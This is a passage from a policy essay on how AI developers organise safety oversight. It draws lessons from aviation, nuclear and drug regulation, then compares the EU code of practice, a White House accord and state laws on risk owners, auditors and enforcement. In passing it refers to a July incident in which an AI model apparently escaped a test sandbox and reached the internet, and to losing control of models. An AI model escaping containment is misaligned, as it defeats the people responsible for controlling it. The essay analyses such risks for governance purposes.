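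But complexity is a poor reason to continue at the same speed. If a nuclear operator told the regulator that each new reactor behaved in ways nobody could foresee, the regulator would tell it not to start the reactor, rather than accept a less rigorous safety case. Robinson and OpenAI agree that today's methods can't meet aviation's standard, but disagree about what a company may do until they can. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He thinks the next failures could be too serious to learn from. OpenAI responded that it keeps tightening its security procedures, makes sure its models don't outgrow its ability to manage them, and pauses training or delays launches when it needs to.

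OpenAI's argument for learning from experience is also reasonable. Its safeguards improved after the July attack because staff could see what had gone wrong, and aviation learned in much the same way. Robinson's demand for near-perfection on the first try would, taken literally, rule out almost any new technology. It makes more sense for the few irreversible failures, such as completely losing control of a model, than for a chatbot that flatters people.

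By November, OpenAI had gone further than its September guidelines. Control Room turned what the company had called an aspiration into a requirement for running any experiment that uses agents. In September, Mowshowitz thought that fully carrying out the plan would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice, though he wasn't sure it would be enough. It is still unclear who approves the safety cases, what standard they use, and how often they reject one.

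A bad safety case can be worse than none. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that.

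### What developers could copy

AI developers could adopt some of these practices without any new science. A developer could quarantine every new model version until someone outside the product team releases it, as a drug factory does with each batch. OpenAI's Control Room already works this way for research jobs. A developer could also follow NASA's practice of having objectors sign a statement alongside the executive who overrules them. And it could write a version of the nuclear rule on cost and schedule into its reviewers' contracts, as long as the managers they check no longer controlled their pay and redundancy rankings. Boeing still hadn't fully made that change by 2024.

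The AI industry could also adopt aviation's approach to accidents now. Under international rules, investigators try to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, without assigning blame. Hassan Shahidi, head of the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, said in the Straits Times article *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that this learning culture is especially relevant to AI. An on-call engineer who advised against stopping a test would probably speak more freely to such an investigator than to her employer's lawyers.

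Peer review would need more adaptation. In 1979, most American utilities had regional monopolies, so an engineer visiting another utility's plant wasn't learning a competitor's secrets. The utilities also had a strong common interest in safety because one more accident could have closed all their plants. AI developers may now share some of that fear, but they compete for the same customers. They could probably review each other's sandboxes, shift handovers and incident drills without seeing how anyone trains a model. But a company loses little by ignoring a bad grade that nobody outside sees, so someone with more power than a peer would still need to act on the results.

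The FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing would be the riskiest practice to copy. The FAA had a detailed rulebook, decades of experience, and engineers who could in principle take the work back, and it still didn't understand MCAS. An AI agency that began by letting developers' own staff certify models on its behalf would solve its shortage of experts, but it might never learn enough to notice a mistake. The public would see a government certificate for a model that only the developer's employees had examined.

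Adding more signatures could mislead people in a similar way. If five reviewers rely on one report from the team that built the model, they have only that team's evidence. Johnson & Johnson caught the contaminated vaccine because it tested the material itself. The equivalent at an AI developer is a reviewer with her own tests, her own access to the model, and enough computing power to run the tests before launch.

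## What do laws and agreements require of a developer's internal structure?

No American agency has to approve a frontier model before release, but governments have started to address how developers organise their safety work. Europe has the most detailed rules. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a July 2025 code of practice, divides responsibility for risk among four roles. The White House accord of September 2026 sets out a similar structure in one page. Laws in California and New York mostly let developers choose their own structure but require them to describe it.

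The European chapter applies to companies whose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

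### The EU code's four roles

Companies that sign the chapter promise, in Measure 8.1, to define who oversees, owns, monitors and gives assurance about systemic risk. These roles closely match the board and the three lines in the IIA's model. The measure also describes an arrangement that counts as compliance.

Under that arrangement, a committee of directors, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees the company's risk management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee both appear to qualify. Another "suitable independent body", such as a council, can provide the oversight instead. That option is easier to abuse because Measure 8.1 sets no test for whether a council is independent, and a chief executive could pick its members.

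The risk owners are top executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They delegate parts of this job to managers of particular research areas or products. The people who want a launch are therefore responsible for its consequences, as Schuett recommends. But the code lets several executives share ownership, whereas Schuett would assign it to one.

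Shared controls don't fit this scheme well. Many tests relied on the Artifactory service that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet, but it wasn't a product or a research area. A company could assign an owner to every product and research area and still have nobody responsible for such a service.

At least one other top executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the owners' work, including by conducting risk assessments. That person must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. This is the strictest separation in Measure 8.1, and it could pose a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic. Mia Glaese at OpenAI and Jared Kaplan at Anthropic have each combined senior roles in safety and research. Either could count as a risk owner, but their company would need a different executive to do the monitoring.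 The companies may already have named one in documents they send to regulators.

Finally, a head of internal audit or someone similar tells the directors whether the company's risk management is adequate. An internal audit function "or equivalent" supports that person, with outside assurance where appropriate. At a company without safety auditors, a small team that tests controls and reports to the directors might reasonably count as equivalent, but a safety team that reports to the head of research shouldn't.

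None of this detail is compulsory, even for a company that has signed. A signatory must still define the four responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits its structure, using internal and external assurance providers "if available". If it follows the detailed arrangement, officials presume that it has complied with Measure 8.1. A company that puts research and monitoring under the same executive loses that presumption, but it can still argue that its own arrangement is good enough. At a smaller company, a single director can take on the oversight, and the directors can provide the assurance themselves by periodically assessing the company's work.

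### Resources, culture and dismissal

A monitor can do little without staff, so Measure 8.2 requires directors and top executives to oversee how much staff, money, information and computing power goes to everyone with a role in managing risk. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which never got the computing power it was promised, shows why computing power belongs on the list. The measure requires only that resources be appropriate for the risks and sets no minimum share, but a team denied promised resources could now cite it.

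Measure 8.3 commits companies to a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what that could involve. Some are vague, such as setting the right tone from the top. Others are easy to check, such as surveying staff anonymously about whether they are comfortable raising concerns, and tracking whether managers act on reports that arrive through internal channels. The list also includes incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and protection for people who report risks to the authorities. Because these are examples rather than separate requirements, a company that never surveys its staff hasn't necessarily broken the code.

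The three measures touch on four of the five tests of a reviewer's independence (reporting line, pay, budget and access) but not the fifth, dismissal. A developer could follow the European arrangement fully and still let its chief executive replace the chief risk officer or the head of audit. The IIA's model does protect the head of audit from this.

### What the Commission can enforce

The code is voluntary, and a company may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act and justify its own methods of complying.

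The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model and order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission enforces the Act, not the code, and the Act has no rule against an executive responsible for monitoring also having a role in research. A badly organised developer would more likely face enforcement for failing to assess and reduce systemic risks, with its organisation as part of the evidence.

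Signatories must also give the Commission's AI Office information that the public lacks. Their safety frameworks must describe how they allocate responsibility, and the office gets an unredacted copy. For each model, they must explain how they decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office may therefore know who is responsible for a developer's classifiers even though the published framework names nobody.

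The AI Office may not be able to do much with a company's report on a model before launch, because the report isn't due until the company puts the model on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim version in the meantime. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

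The office may also lack the staff to review these reports critically. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also complained that nobody there was responsible for tracking frontier AI development. If that is still true, the office has the same kind of gap in responsibility that the code is meant to close at the companies.

Incident reports have a narrower weakness. A signatory must make a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cyber breach, and must also supply a root cause analysis. But the required contents mostly cover what the model did and which safeguards failed, so a company could describe the July escape in full without naming who had the power to stop the test or who approved the restart.

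### The White House accord's four layers

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review points out that it creates no legal duty or penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The one-page document has four layers:

1. The company has internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model gets into technical systems in unintended ways.
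2. An internal team determines whether the controls work as intended and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection really work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the inside and outside checkers, and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The accord has no clear counterpart to the EU's risk owner. It requires the company to have controls, but it doesn't make any executive accountable for the risk that remains when every control works as designed.

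The accord also has no stated rule about whom the internal team works for, so the team could report to the manager who runs the controls and still send its findings to the board committee. That would be better than having no route to the board, but the manager could cut the team's budget, choose its leader, and dispute a critical report before any director saw it.

The National Law Review notes that the accord also doesn't prescribe what the committee must do when an auditor identifies a serious problem. Suppose an outside auditor discovers days before a launch that a sandbox lets models reach the internet. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company repairs the sandbox, but the company can launch on schedule and repair it the following month without clearly breaking the accord. Because the audit reports don't have to be public, outsiders may learn only that an audit took place.

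### The December deadlines

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, its members met the AI accord's signatories to set dates. The White House announced the results in a statement on X, according to the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco (*EUA*, 2026). A Reuters dispatch published by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), quotes much of the statement.

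| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

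The White House says the signatories "committed" to the minimum standards but "will aim" to hold the board meeting. The weaker wording is a little surprising, since the meeting may be the easiest of the four tasks. The dates don't change the accord's legal status, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still calls it "nonbinding".

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies must hire an auditor a month before they must finish the standards that the auditor would presumably use. The committee's review is due on the same day as the standards. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take longer than a month, so an auditor hired on 31 December couldn't normally finish one by 31 January. At its first meeting, the committee will probably have a plan and management's own account to review. That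 is a reasonable start, as long as nobody presents it as a clean audit.

Folha de Pernambuco adds that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. Developers have the knowledge to write good standards, but they also have an incentive to favor ones they already meet.

The government's own incentives are mixed. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on the meeting, describes the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America the world leader in AI. Officials with that goal might push hard for better security, because stolen model weights would help a rival country, but they would have less reason to support an auditor whose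 finding would hold back an American model.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The sharpest public criticism of the accord concerns its third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both keep the promise of an independent assessment even if one assessment were far less rigorous than the other. The accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

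One of her examples is a firm that audits controls it helped to design. Another is an evaluator that honestly assesses only a few safeguards and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

The choice of which controls to audit can determine whether the auditor finds the broken ones. Suppose a developer has 40 controls, four of which don't work. An auditor who tests ten at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one broken control. If the developer chooses the ten, and knows or suspects which controls are weak, the chance can fall to zero, though the auditor's report on those ten would still be accurate.

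Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships before work begins, use defined criteria, state in their reports what they excluded, and have their quality independently reviewed. Her article discloses that she runs a firm selling accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from rules that favour such firms. But most of her proposals would be as inconvenient for an accredited firm with a conflict of interest as for anyone else.

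Accreditation is the more debatable part. She acknowledges that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. METR's staff could probably judge a claim about a deceptive model much better than an accounting firm could, but they might fail a conventional accreditation test. A firm could pass that test and still depend on the developer for other business. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an embedded evaluator caused a dispute over this kind of commercial tie.

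It would make more sense to apply strict rules on financial ties and scope to every assessor, and to match the expertise to the question. The auditor shouldn't sell other services to the developer or have helped build the controls, and should choose which controls to test. The board committee, not the executives who run the controls, should hire the auditor and approve the fee. The developer would still pay for its own audit, as listed companies do for their accounts, but those executives could no longer fire the auditor.

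### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. It must also describe how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, and how it uses third parties to assess risks. The law doesn't require a company to appoint a risk officer or hire an auditor. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that section.

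California's law requires a developer to comply with the framework it writes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer put the White House accord's four layers into that framework, the attorney general could enforce what is now a voluntary promise.

Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A developer that promises its board committee "will review" every launch breaks the law if it skips one, but not if it promised only that the committee "may review" launches. A lawyer would have recommended the phrase "may be reviewed" in OpenAI's November post, though that may not be why OpenAI used it.

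New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties to publish and follow a framework. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers, whose staff could in time learn to recognize a badly run release process. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

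Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with the outside checkers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of auditor misconduct. This addresses part of Desai's complaint, although a register mostly shows who the auditors are, not whether they are any good.

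The federal government may still override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The White House (2026) has also proposed a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A court or Congress would have to act, because neither an executive order nor a proposal can repeal a state law. The House draft that would replace SB 53 hasn't passed.

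| Instrument | Who owns the risk | Who challenges | Who assures | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 8.1 | Executives who run research or products | An executive outside those businesses, and a board committee or independent body | A head of audit or equivalent, with outside help as appropriate | The Commission, through the AI Act |
| White House accord | Not specified | An internal team and an independent board committee | An outside auditor or evaluator | Nobody |
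| California SB 53 | The developer decides, and describes its governance | Not specified | No audit required, but the developer describes its use of third parties | California's attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer decides, and describes its governance | Not specified | No audit required | New York's attorney general, with a new oversight office |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Not covered | Not covered | Private certifiers | The attorney general, who would license the certifiers |
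| California AB 1405, as introduced | Not covered | Not covered | Auditors who enrol with the state | A state agency would keep the register |

### Self-policing or paperwork?

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and that the vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing. The companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

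Speed is one good argument for self-policing. If the companies meet their deadlines, they will have outside auditors 93 days after signing the accord. The EU's experts spent nine months drafting their chapter, and enforcement began more than a year after that. Developers also understand their models better than any regulator, and a detailed technical rule could be obsolete before it took effect. The National Law Review suggests that a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests would stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model.

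These points support flexible rules, but they don't show that the rules should be unenforceable. A legislature could require an independent audit and let the auditors decide how to test a classifier. The accord itself includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* nevertheless describes the agreement as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

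Even a voluntary structure can have legal effects. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore clear warnings of a serious problem. After the 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware judge let such a case against Boeing's directors go ahead, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. If an AI developer's committee receives a written audit finding, its members can't later claim that nobody told them. But these lawsuits come after the harm, and they compensate the company rather than the people who were hurt.

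The worry about paperwork arises because a company can gain by ignoring its own structure. In the invented launch, a delay costs $40 million. If regulators have a 20% chance of detecting that the company skipped a required review, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make skipping it unprofitable. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover is $300 million, which would be enough if the Commission were willing to impose most of it. The accord has no fine, so it relies on embarrassment, which requires the reports to be published, and they are not.

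Enforcement alone doesn't stop compliance from being only paperwork. Davis-Besse and Credit Suisse both had the required reviewers and a regulator above them, but their controls still failed. A developer can likewise appoint a risk officer, an audit team and a committee that meets quarterly without any of them ever changing a launch decision.

Rules would be harder to satisfy only on paper if they specified what a company must do after certain events, as well as which positions it must have. For example, if an auditor reported that an important control didn't work, the law could require the company to fix it before the next release, or require the directors to sign their reasons for going ahead and send them to a regulator within a few days. A similar rule would fit easily into the accord's fourth layer, and the companies could adopt it before the committees first meet in January.
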